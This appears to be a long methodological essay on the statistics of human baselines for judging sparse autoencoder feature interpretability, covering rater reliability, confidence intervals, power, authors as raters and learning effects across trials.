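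The high correlation also depends on having both clear and opaque features in the sample. If the sample had only clear features, with true accuracies spread evenly between 75% and 100%, reliability with the same numbers of trials would drop to about 0.43 for the rater and 0.71 for the judge, because the real differences between features would be small. Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate only about 0.55 with the rater. The result of 0.83 supports using Claude to separate clear features from opaque ones, but it is weak evidence that Claude can rank the clear ones.

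Noise also inflates the best scores. A feature with 14 of 15 trials correct scores 93%, but some features score that high partly by luck. The best estimate of its true accuracy multiplies the score's distance from the average (64%) by the reliability (0.81), which gives 64 + 0.81 × (93 − 64) ≈ 87%. A researcher who picks the top-scoring features as examples can expect them to score a little lower on new trials.

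### Did the two raters see the same trials?

Paulo and Belrose ran a separate, smaller check of agreement, in which two people judged 40 features with only 3 to 5 trials per feature. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

A standard way to get an interval for a correlation *r* from *N* features is to transform it to

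$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then take *z* ± 1.96/√(*N* − 3) and transform both ends back. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the correlations in the study.

| Scores compared | Features | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and Claude, preprint | 56 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Human and Claude, ICLR version | 105 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Human and unnamed judge, ICLR version | 105 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
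| Two raters | 40 | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| Claude and one rater | 40 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude and the other rater | 40 | 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.82 |

With 40 features, a correlation of 0.87 is compatible with anything from good to almost perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues also used two raters and 40 features, and found a rank correlation of 0.865 between the raters' plausibility scores, with practically the same interval (0.76 to 0.93).

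The correlation of 0.87 between the raters is hard to explain if they saw different trials. Suppose both had the same true accuracy on every feature and each got a separate random set of trials. Their scores would still differ by chance, and the expected correlation would equal the reliability, which is 0.46 with three trials, 0.53 with four and 0.58 with five. The whole interval for the observed correlation lies above this range. Even if the standard deviation between features were 28 points, the highest expected correlation with five trials would be only 0.67.

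One possible explanation is that the 40 features varied more than those in the main study. But to reach 0.87 with four trials, the true accuracies would need a standard deviation of about 38 points. For nearly every feature, raters would have to either always answer correctly or guess at random, and the larger sample doesn't show that pattern.

The simpler explanation for the correlation is that both raters judged the same trials, though the paper doesn't say whether they did. Some sets of five snippets contain an obvious intruder and others don't, so raters who see the same sets tend to get the same ones right and wrong. The correlation would then be good evidence that the two raters respond alike to the same snippets, but it wouldn't show that either would give a feature the same score with new snippets, which is the main uncertainty with 3 to 5 trials.

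The 0.69 correlation with Claude may reflect the rater's small number of trials rather than poor judging by Claude. If Claude's score came from 50 or more fresh trials and the rater's from four, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.70. The other correlation with Claude, 0.86, is surprisingly high by that standard, which suggests that Claude's scores, too, may have come from some of the same trials as the raters'.

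The difference between 0.86 and 0.69 may be real even though their intervals overlap. Both correlations involve the same features and the same scores from Claude, and the two raters' scores are very similar. In a test that accounts for this, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. The test is only approximate for scores with so few possible values, but it suggests that Claude did match one rater better than the other on this material. If the rater whom Claude matched better also did most of the main study, another person might have produced a correlation below 0.83.

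The same caution applies to comparisons between automatic methods. Paulo and Belrose also tested a method that needs less compute, in which a small model turns each snippet into a list of numbers and checks whether a new snippet lies closer to the activating examples than to the others. In the ICLR version, its scores correlate at 0.78 with the human ones, against 0.75 for the unnamed LLM judge. With 105 features, the interval around 0.78 runs from 0.69 to 0.85, so the data can't show which method's scores are closer to the human ones. The paper rightly describes the two as about equal.

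### Trials, features and raters

A study's average accuracy depends on which trials, which features and which raters happened to be in it. Suppose that *R* raters each do *n* trials on each of *F* features. If all three are random samples, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{FR}^2}{FR} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{FRn}$$

The new terms are σ_R², for how much raters differ in overall accuracy, and σ_FR², for how much they differ in which features they find easy. Only the last term contains *n*, so more trials shrink that term towards zero and leave the others unchanged. A researcher who wants to know how people in general would do can't replace a second rater with a thousand more trials from the first, because those trials only measure the first rater more precisely.

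The intruder study illustrates how large the terms are. With 105 features and 15 trials each, the choice of features contributes a standard error of about 2.2 points and the trials contribute 1.1. Together they give an interval of roughly 59% to 69% around the average of 64%. This interval applies only to the people who did the rating. Paulo and Belrose report only an overall human average, so readers can't estimate how much raters differ. If people's overall accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, and raters found the same features easy, the standard error would be as follows.

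| Design | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, 15 trials per feature | 1,575 | 5.6 points |
| One rater, 30 trials per feature | 3,150 | 5.5 points |
| Two raters who share 15 trials per feature | 1,575 | 4.3 points |
| Ten raters who share 15 trials per feature | 1,575 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the number of trials one rater completes barely reduces the error, but splitting the original trials evenly between two raters reduces it by almost a quarter.

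The number of features imposes a similar limit. If a study has 40 features, the choice of features alone contributes 3.6 points of error, however many people and trials it has. For the same reason, 26 features per layer are too few for comparing layers in the intruder study, because the difference between two layers would have a 95% interval of about 14 points either way.

Researchers can avoid the rater term by making a narrower claim, such as "These two people found the intruder 64% of the time", which they can support without a sample of raters. The term also matters less when the same person judges two SAEs, because a generally sharp-eyed rater does better on both and the advantage cancels out, although raters may still differ in which SAE they find easier. This is why Smith and Little could treat each observer as a separate replication of a comparison, and why a single rater's absolute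 score is weaker evidence than the same rater's comparison.

Psychologists who study language learned about this problem because they had often tested whether a result would hold for new participants while treating the few dozen words in the experiment as the whole language. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, a test that generalised only over people, or only over words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as it should.

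Running both tests separately is better than running one, but it isn't a complete solution. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which examines the same error in brain imaging, recommends a single statistical model that treats both people and stimuli as random samples. For an interpretability baseline, the model would treat raters and features this way, though two raters provide very little information about raters in general.

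In AI evaluation, ignoring who gave each rating can make a difference between models look more statistically significant than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models by repeatedly redrawing ratings from real datasets. In one dataset, 123 people had all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the calculation ignored who had given each rating, and 0.045 when it included that information. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

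Redrawing data in this way is called bootstrapping, and it is also the easiest way to put an interval on a small baseline. The researcher draws features from the sample with replacement, then draws trials within each feature, recalculates the result, and repeats this a thousand times. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend the method for findings about circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. They redrew the input data 100 times and found that the resulting circuits varied considerably. They also note that researchers seldom report such uncertainty. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in the procedure for automated scoring add further variance. Bootstrapping can't make up for having too few raters, because every redraw from a pool of two can include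 only those two.

### How many ratings are enough?

How much a small study can show depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference of that size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from language research. If 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another, a study with 100 people has more than 80% power to detect the preference, but a study with 25 people has only about 30%. The smaller study reaches significance only when the observed preference happens to be large, so its significant results tend to overstate the real preference.

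Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons, from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference, in which people rated texts on a scale. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters. They simulated a typical study of three raters and 100 items, using estimates of how much raters and items vary in several large datasets. With high variation, as in most of these datasets, such a study could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale. Even with low variation, it would usually miss a difference of a twentieth of the scale. These studies rated generated text, but a baseline with two raters and 40 features has even fewer raters and items.

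For reaction-time experiments, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people each responding to 40 stimuli. Interpretability researchers don't need to match this number, because the differences they look for can be far larger than the small differences in speed that these experiments measure. For instance, a modest sample would be enough to detect the 45-point gap between features and neurons on the biography task in Marks and colleagues' study.

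Researchers with a fixed budget must also choose between more items and more ratings of each item, and the advice differs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. Pandita and colleagues instead recommend more raters per item.

The disagreement is mostly about what the ratings are for. Adding items does the most to improve an average over items, but measuring how opinions on a single item are distributed requires many ratings of that item. The results of Pandita and colleagues fit this explanation. For the toxic comments, one rating per comment was the best use of the budget when the measure was plain accuracy, while measures that compared the full range of people's answers generally needed more ratings per comment. Intruder detection has a correct answer, so a study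 of average accuracy should favour more features. The case for more raters is stronger when people rate how interpretable a feature seems, because those ratings are closer to opinions.

### Two ways to spend 600 trials

Suppose two raters have time for 300 intruder trials each. If they want to score individual features, perhaps to use them for monitoring a model, they should test a few features many times each. With ten features and 60 trials per feature, a feature that raters get right 65% of the time would have a standard error of about 6 points, or an interval of 12 points either way. That is enough to tell a clear feature from a mediocre one, and a feature whose true score is in the middle of a 20-point bin would score within that bin about nine times in ten.

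Each rater could do 30 of the 60 trials on every feature, using different snippets. A large gap between their scores for a feature would be a warning, but with so few trials, only gaps of more than about 24 points could be distinguished from chance. Results on the ten features would be weak evidence about the rest of the SAE.

To compare two SAEs, the raters should do almost the opposite. Each SAE gets 300 trials, and researchers must choose how many features to spread them over. The table assumes that features vary as much as they did in the intruder study and that both raters judge both SAEs in mixed order.

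| Features per SAE | Trials per feature | Standard error for one feature at 65% | Standard error of the difference between SAEs | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 48 points | 3.9 points | 11 points |
| 150 | 2 | 34 points | 4.3 points | 12 points |
| 60 | 5 | 21 points | 5.4 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 15 | 12 points | 7.9 points | 22 points |
| 5 | 60 | 6 points | 14.6 points | 41 points |

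The smallest difference that the same 600 trials can detect is 11 points with one trial per feature and 22 points with 15, the number typical of the intruder study. Using one trial per feature also prevents the rater from learning about a feature from earlier trials, but it makes it impossible to estimate how much the features differ. Running two trials on each of 150 features reduces precision only slightly and makes that estimate possible, so it is probably the better design for a first study.

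Even 11 points may be too coarse for the comparisons SAE researchers care about most. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the automated measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that even the most reliable one is poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE. If two variants differed by 5 points in intruder accuracy, a human study would need about 1,450 features from each, with one trial per feature, to have 80% power. At 20 seconds per trial, those 2,900 trials would take about 16 hours, or one day of work for each of two raters.

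## Does it matter that the raters are the authors?

Adding trials and features makes a baseline more precise, but it doesn't correct for raters who differ from the people they represent. Authors differ from other raters because they know which result would support their paper. They also know the material and the task, often because they built both. They have usually worked together too, so they share assumptions about what features look like and how to read unclear cases.

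### Three effects and the tasks they reach

An author who hopes her features are interpretable may accept weaker evidence that they are. In the signal detection model described earlier, this lowers her cut-off, so the features seem more interpretable even though she understands them no better. Forced choice removes the cut-off, but she can still influence the result outside the trials, for example by deciding which features to include or when to stop collecting data.

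Familiarity with a task raises *d′*, the ability to tell fitting texts from others, so it improves forced-choice scores. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, for example, only the intruder has random highlights. Someone who designed the task knows this from the first trial and can look for the snippet with arbitrary highlights without working out what the feature means. Other raters can use this trick only if they discover it during the task.

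Shared assumptions mainly affect agreement, which is why Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, warns against choosing close acquaintances as raters. Suppose two raters label 40 features, of which 30 are clear and 10 have two plausible readings, only one of them right. Two strangers who guess on the unclear features will agree on about 35 of the 40 and each get about 35 right. Two colleagues with the same habits will pick the same readings and agree on all 40. If those habits lead to the right reading half the time, each colleague still gets only 35 right.

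In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two co-authors labelled three batches of errors and discussed their disagreements between batches. Their exact agreement on error type rose from 63% to 69% and then to 76%. The gain could have come from the written guidelines, which they also improved, or from an understanding they reached in conversation that new annotators wouldn't share. A third person working from the guidelines alone could show how much each contributed. The annotators of *AI2D-RST* (2019), a collection of science diagrams, had helped develop the labelling scheme they used. The project's researchers acknowledge that this probably made the labels partly circular, and they recommend a test with naive annotators whose tasks don't rely on the scheme's own concepts.

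| Task | Knowing the hypothesis | Knowing the material and task | Sharing assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability rating | Can shift scores directly | Makes patterns easier to spot | Raises agreement, and no answer key exposes shared errors |
| Description | Can steer the rater towards an expected meaning | Suggests better candidate meanings | Makes descriptions more alike |
| Prediction from a description | Little direct effect | Raises accuracy | Helps raters read vague wording as its writer meant it |
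| Intruder detection | Little direct effect | Raises accuracy | Can cause the same wrong choices, which the answer key exposes |

### The case for authors

Matching photographs to image units takes little training, and experts did about as well as lay people in the Tübingen laboratory, but many other displays are much harder to read. *DECODE* (2026) tested its tool for diagnosing failures in automated interpretation with three interpretability researchers instead of a controlled user study, because the task requires so much knowledge of the field. The three had between one and three years of experience and still received a 30-minute tutorial.

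In a workshop for *PatchLens* (2026), thirteen philosophy graduate students tried logit lens, a technique that shows which words are most likely at each layer of a model. They found the results hard to evaluate. When asked what they thought of interpretability techniques, several declined to give an opinion or said they trusted logit lens because of their contact with the facilitators. Researchers who recruit novices and train them in person therefore risk passing on their own opinions.

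Outsiders also need more time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study of two SAE features from an image model, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. Although these concepts are simple, explaining the two features and predicting their activations took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, 40 features would take each person more than eight hours. The researchers later removed responses in which the explanations of both features were missing or very vague. This protects against careless answers, but an honest outsider would also write "I don't know" about a confusing feature, so such exclusions can overstate how clear features are to outsiders.

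Authors have a strong reason to concentrate that paid strangers may lack. In the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, crowdworkers gave about 488,000 judgements. Only 46% of these came from workers who had passed quality control, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

Because authors are motivated and practiced, their scores are particularly suited to setting an upper bound, which is how Zimmermann and colleagues used them in their 2021 study. If the people who built an intruder task score 30% on a feature, where chance is 20%, outsiders are unlikely to do much better, but if the builders score 90%, outsiders might score 90% or 50%. Paulo and Belrose's finding that one feature in seven scored below 30% is therefore safer to apply to other people than their finding that a third scored above 80%.

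Author accuracy is only an approximate upper bound on human accuracy, because a programmer may do better than any author on a feature for unclosed brackets. The bound also applies only to tasks with a correct answer. If an author gives an interpretability rating of 12, an outsider may give a higher one. Researchers who use author scores as a bound should call them the accuracy of experts who know the task, because "human accuracy" suggests that anyone could match it.

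### When another panel gives another answer

Most evidence that changing the raters can change a conclusion comes from research on text quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One LLM judge also scored all the summaries. Across the four qualities, its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

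The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since the reliability of their average ratings was at least 0.82 for every quality, compared with at least 0.71 for the experts. Across six judge models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the largest model's did.

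Narayanan then found that differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers were consistently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, since their ratings depended more on the article. Their ratings could not have been used to rank the systems, and the usual reliability check would not have revealed this.

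Raters of features could fail in the same way, for instance by giving high scores whenever the snippets are easy to read, whichever SAE the feature comes from. Researchers can test for this by calculating how much of the variance in scores the choice of SAE explains. A share near zero is ambiguous, though, because it is also the correct result when two SAEs are equally good.

Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 in the second. The study therefore can't separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of how they worked. It doesn't establish that the experts were right and the crowdworkers wrong, and Narayanan draws no conclusion about the raters' skill.

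*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in 200 conversations in which one person comforts another. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a language model. The model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across 21 questions). The corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was only 0.17. Even the experts disagreed when a question was vague. They agreed well on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences (0.76) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29).

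A machine translation study offers a cleaner comparison because it varied the raters while keeping the scale the same. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, most of them from WMT 2020. Professional translators marked every error and its severity. Their rankings differed greatly from the official ones, and for Chinese-to-English the two correlated negatively. One German version, in which linguists had paraphrased a human translation, ranked last of ten in the official evaluation but third with the professionals.

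Some of that difference comes from the method, since the official raters gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of marking errors. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals score the translations on the same 0–6 scale. The two groups' published rankings were nearly the same for English–German (rank correlation of about 0.94) but very different for Chinese–English (about 0.34). Part of the Chinese–English difference may be noise, because the crowdworkers' averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and each segment had one rating from a crowdworker but three from professionals.

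The official English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators. Their ranking correlates at only 0.43 with the ranking based on marked errors, while the crowdworkers' ranking on the 0-to-6 scale correlates at 0.90. The official ranking used less than half as many ratings per segment, so this doesn't show that researchers judge worse than crowdworkers, but it is a reason not to assume that they judge better.

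The two professional groups shared no members and used different methods, but they ranked the translations almost identically. Baselines with author raters have no second, independent group of experts to check the ratings. Narayanan and Freitag and colleagues show that the choice of panel can matter, but neither study tested whether authorship does, because neither compared authors with independent experts.

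### Researchers and outsiders on the same items

A study in linguistics comes closer to testing whether authorship matters. Linguists often support a theory with their own judgments of which sentences are acceptable, and critics have suspected that knowing the theory influences those judgments. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) randomly selected 148 pairs of sentence types from a leading journal, where the published article had treated one type in each pair as better, and tested them on 936 people without linguistic training. When asked to choose between the two, participants significantly preferred the linguists' choice in 95% of the pairs. On a rating scale, the figure was 88%.

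Sprouse and colleagues point out that either side could be wrong about the remaining 5%. A linguist may be influenced by theory, but an untrained reader may reject a sentence because it is implausible or she has misread its structure. They suggest giving the disputed sentences to people with different amounts of linguistic knowledge, to see whether that knowledge causes the disagreement.

In *SNAP Judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues tested 100 more contrasts from the same journal, and people's average ratings favoured the expected sentence in every one. They still consider an error rate of 5% too high, because a typical paper with 33 examples would contain one or two doubtful ones. The contrasts also ranged in size from almost nothing to very large, which a linguist's simple verdict doesn't show. They propose a small check in which seven outsiders each choose between the two kinds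 of sentence, using seven different examples. If people had no real preference, all seven would side with the linguist less than 1% of the time. The same check could test an author's claim that one SAE's features are clearer than another's, although few people have the kind of practice with features that every native speaker has with sentences.

In other labelling tasks, authors and outsiders seem to agree more when the instructions determine the answer more precisely. For *LINEAGE* (2026), a dataset about how AI papers build on earlier work, an author and two independent annotators labelled 50 papers using rules that required evidence for each label. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, the author scored 0.97 and 0.98 against the two annotators, who scored 0.98 against each other.

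In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the first author and a professional annotation team sorted 90 items without knowing which system had produced them. Their kappa was 0.17, and the researchers concluded that their categories didn't determine how an item should be sorted. Two language models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 on the same items. If the researchers had relied on those two models, or on two like-minded colleagues, they might not have noticed the problem.

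*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) falls between these cases. Its researchers labelled factors that might influence an AI agent's actions, but did not count agreement within their own team as evidence of reliability. Instead, three outsiders with PhD-level training relabelled 300 cases. The outsiders' consensus matched 79% of the original labels. They agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.61), so the mismatches may not be the researchers' errors.

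*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a more reassuring comparison from social science. Three untrained coders disagreed with the original annotators or with subject specialists no more than they disagreed with each other. But this is a lenient test, because in some of the studies the coders disagreed with each other a good deal.

In interpretability research, direct comparisons of authors with outsiders seem to exist only for image models. Besides the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, there is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). Its researchers rated 640 displays per layer as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. The displays were a random mixture of SAE features and neurons, and the researchers didn't know which was which. To guard against their own bias, they had 16 students with no special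 knowledge of the field do the same task for about two hours each. Both groups found features significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

The ranking therefore didn't depend on the authors, which is good evidence that the same holds for other comparisons with a large gap and proper blinding. The study is weaker evidence that other people would agree with an author's rating of a single feature, because it compares the groups' overall verdicts and doesn't report how often they gave the same unit the same rating. There appears to be no such comparison for features of language models.

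### An experiment that would settle it

A single paper can't measure the effect of authorship well, because it has only a few authors and they may be better or worse raters than the people they are compared with. Several teams could solve this by exchanging features. Suppose ten teams each contribute an SAE and two raters. Every rater does 100 intruder trials on features from her own team's SAE and 100 on features from other teams, with one trial per feature. Each trial goes to one rater from the team that trained the SAE and one from another team.

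Differences in rater skill or feature difficulty can't explain an average difference between the halves, because a skilled rater does well on both halves and an easy feature helps both of its raters. General expertise can't explain it either, because all the raters are interpretability researchers. If the advantage on one's own features varied between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with these 20 raters would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 5 points. At 20 seconds per trial, each rater would need a little over an hour.

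The same people would rate a second set of features for interpretability, again half from their own team. If they gave their own team's features higher ratings but were no better at finding intruders in them, wishful judgement would be the likely cause. If they were also better at finding intruders, familiarity would explain at least part of the difference in ratings. If teammates agreed with each other more than with equally accurate raters from other teams, they would probably share assumptions. A group of outsiders could do the same trials to show how far the researchers' scores apply to other people. A recorded tutorial would train them without any contact with the teams.

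## What does a rater carry over from one trial to the next?

Authors know something about their features before the first trial, and every human rater learns more during the study, but an LLM judge usually doesn't. Paulo and Belrose ran each of the model's intruder trials in a fresh context, so each prompt contained only some worked examples and the trial's five snippets. Their human raters could remember earlier trials. Four of the five snippets in a trial activate the feature, so a rater who reaches the fifteenth trial on the musical-instrument feature has already seen up to 56 genuine examples, while the model has only the four in the current trial.

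### Learning, transfer and fatigue

The most obvious carryover is what a rater learns about one feature. This usually helps on later trials, but a rater who settles on a wrong explanation, such as "words from concert reviews", may keep choosing the wrong snippet.

Raters also learn the task itself, which helps them with every feature. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people became faster over roughly their first 25 tweets. Most of the raters Borowski and colleagues interviewed said they had changed their strategy during the experiment.

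A rater can also carry knowledge from one feature or condition to another. Two SAEs trained on the same model may contain nearly the same feature, so a rater who has understood it in one SAE will find it easier to interpret in the other.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over successive batches of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. They may have begun to repeat labels without much thought, although the trend was consistent for only two of them.

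Learning effects can be large when raters get feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by AI, and asked which was the person's. Each pair was new, but the category stayed the same, much as a feature stays the same across intruder trials. Among people who saw the correct answer after each trial, the log-odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rose by 0.053 per trial. Given that group's average accuracy of 65%, this means a rise from roughly 53% on the first trial to 76% on the twentieth. People without feedback averaged 55% and didn't improve. A few of them were wrong most of the time, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule.

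Paulo and Belrose don't say whether their raters saw the correct answers. Even without feedback, raters can learn more from an intruder trial than from a pair of unlabelled texts, because they know that four of the five snippets activate the feature. The lack of improvement in the Czech group that received no feedback is therefore only weak evidence that intruder raters don't learn.

There is also evidence that familiarity can matter very little. The two authors who did the 2021 occlusion task saw the same 180 photographs six times, once to label the main objects and once for each of the five conditions, yet Zimmermann and colleagues found that they did only slightly better than crowdworkers. But the two authors got no feedback on these trials, and the task was hard for everyone.

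### A feature that takes three trials to learn

Suppose a rater finds the intruder 50% of the time on the first three encounters with a feature, then works out what the feature means and scores 70% on the next twelve. The expected average is

$$\frac{3 \times 50\% + 12 \times 70\%}{15} = 66\%$$

A rater without memory would average 50% over any number of trials. The 16-point difference is larger than the standard error of a score from 15 trials, which is about 13 points at this accuracy. More trials would reduce the random error but increase the effect of learning. The same feature would average 58% after five trials, 62.5% after eight and 67% after twenty. Since raters in the intruder study did from 8 to about 20 trials per feature, they had more chance to become familiar with some features than with others.

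The 66% average is too high if the researcher wants to know how clear the feature is from a single set of snippets, for which the figure is 50%. Someone who plans to monitor a model through the feature will study it first, so 70% is a better estimate of how well that person will understand it.

Learning can also hide differences between SAEs. Suppose the features of one SAE are clear at once and score 70% throughout, while those of another follow the pattern above. The first SAE is 20 points ahead on early encounters but only 4 points ahead when scores are averaged over 15 encounters. But correlations with a judge may hardly change. Raters can't learn a feature that has no pattern and have little left to learn about an obvious one, so scores rise most for features between these extremes, and the ranking can stay much the same. People's scores can therefore correlate highly with Claude's even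 when there is a good deal of carryover.

Scores on weak activations call for particular caution because a rater who has learned a feature from strong examples can use that knowledge on weak ones, which might have made no sense alone. This could inflate human accuracy in the lower bands of activation. But Llama 3.1 70B, which had no memory of earlier trials, also scored above chance in those bands across 1,800 features, so the general finding that weak activations carry some meaning doesn't depend on human memory.

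### Are people better than the language model?

Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly scored features as more interpretable than Claude did. They call this "good news" because it suggests that language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't find. They also conclude that the models underestimate how interpretable features are.

Carryover is a bigger threat to the claim of underestimation. Suppose Claude scores 58% on the feature in the example and the rater averages 8 points higher, but the rater was 8 points worse than Claude on the first three encounters, when both had seen about the same amount of material. Claude would then be better at the task, and the rater's average would be higher only because the rater could learn from earlier trials while Claude started afresh each time.

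The reassuring conclusion is less vulnerable to carryover. A rater who reaches 70% after a few examples has found a usable pattern, even if Claude needed fewer. Carryover would weaken the claim that people see such patterns immediately, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Memory is only one possible cause of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been worse at the task than two people who had designed it. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model, before each new trial, the earlier trials that the rater had seen, in the same order. If its accuracy then rose to the human level, the missing history would explain the gap.

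### What shuffling and counterbalancing can fix

Paulo and Belrose switched between features at random, which makes it harder for a rater to keep the last example in mind and stops any one feature from getting all the trials at the end, when the rater is tired. But the rater still sees each feature 10 or 20 times. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* covered only two features in a session and shuffled the images for each participant. Shuffling kept the same images from always coming last, when participants knew the features best, but it couldn't keep participants from learning the features.

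Shuffling protects comparisons better than absolute scores. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators labelled items in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label again on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. As the study notes, such drift affects all groups alike when the order is random, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves. Shuffling would protect a comparison of two SAEs from fatigue and general practice in the same way.

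Some studies present each condition as a block, because constant switching would confuse people. These studies can use *counterbalancing*, in which half the raters start with condition A and half with B. The statistics tutorial *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of reading colour words and naming colours. Practice or boredom would probably affect whichever task came second by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* warns of *differential transfer*, where performance in a condition depends on which other condition came before it.

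Let *a* and *b* be the true scores for A and B, *t*_A the gain on A from having done B first, and *t*_B the gain on B from having done A first. In a counterbalanced study, the expected difference is

$$(a - b) + \frac{t_A - t_B}{2}$$

The last term is zero only if the two gains are equal, and they could easily differ when a study compares descriptions. Suppose method A gives clear descriptions that score 80%, and method B gives vague descriptions of the same features that score 60%. Raters who start with A remember what the features mean and score 75% on B. Raters who start with B learn nothing useful for A and still score 80% on it. The counterbalanced averages are 80% and 67.5%, so the study reports a gap of 12.5 points when the true gap is 20. Using different features for each method would remove most of this transfer.

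Some experiments have found that people learn more in one condition than in another, though the evidence is thin. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), separate groups worked with an AI system, and average error fell between practice and testing by 14.5% in the group given useful explanations, 9.3% in the group given empty ones and 11.3% in the group given none. Borowski and colleagues repeated six trials per condition at the end of their first experiment, and many raters remembered them. Accuracy rose most on trials without reference images, rose slightly with natural images and fell slightly with synthetic ones. However, the ten raters completed only 60 repeated trials per condition, and accuracy with natural images had little room to rise.

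### Giving each rater less

If each rater sees only one condition, nothing can transfer between conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues switched to this design in 2021, partly so they could add conditions later without repeating the old ones. In their online repeat of the laboratory experiment, natural images beat synthetic ones by 19 points, compared with 10 in the original. Transfer may have narrowed the original gap, since raters saw the same units with both kinds of image. Differences in units and raters are at least as likely an explanation, because the second laboratory experiment also showed every rater both kinds of image and its gap was 19 points.

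The cost of this design is that differences between people no longer cancel out. If raters' overall accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of *R* raters differ by chance with a standard error of

$$5\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}} \text{ points}$$

This is about 7 points with one rater per condition, and reducing it to 2 points takes 13 raters per condition. A team with only two raters would do better to have both judge everything, unless it expects very uneven transfer.

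Using separate groups doesn't remove all context either. The psychologist Poulton argued in 1973 that researchers should usually avoid testing one person in several conditions, or should at least check the results with separate groups. Greenwald (1976) replied that people tested in a single condition still bring context from outside the experiment. Context matters most for rating scales, because the correct answer in a forced choice doesn't depend on what else the rater has seen. Raters who see only one SAE may treat its clearest features as the top of the scale, so two SAEs of different quality get similar average ratings.

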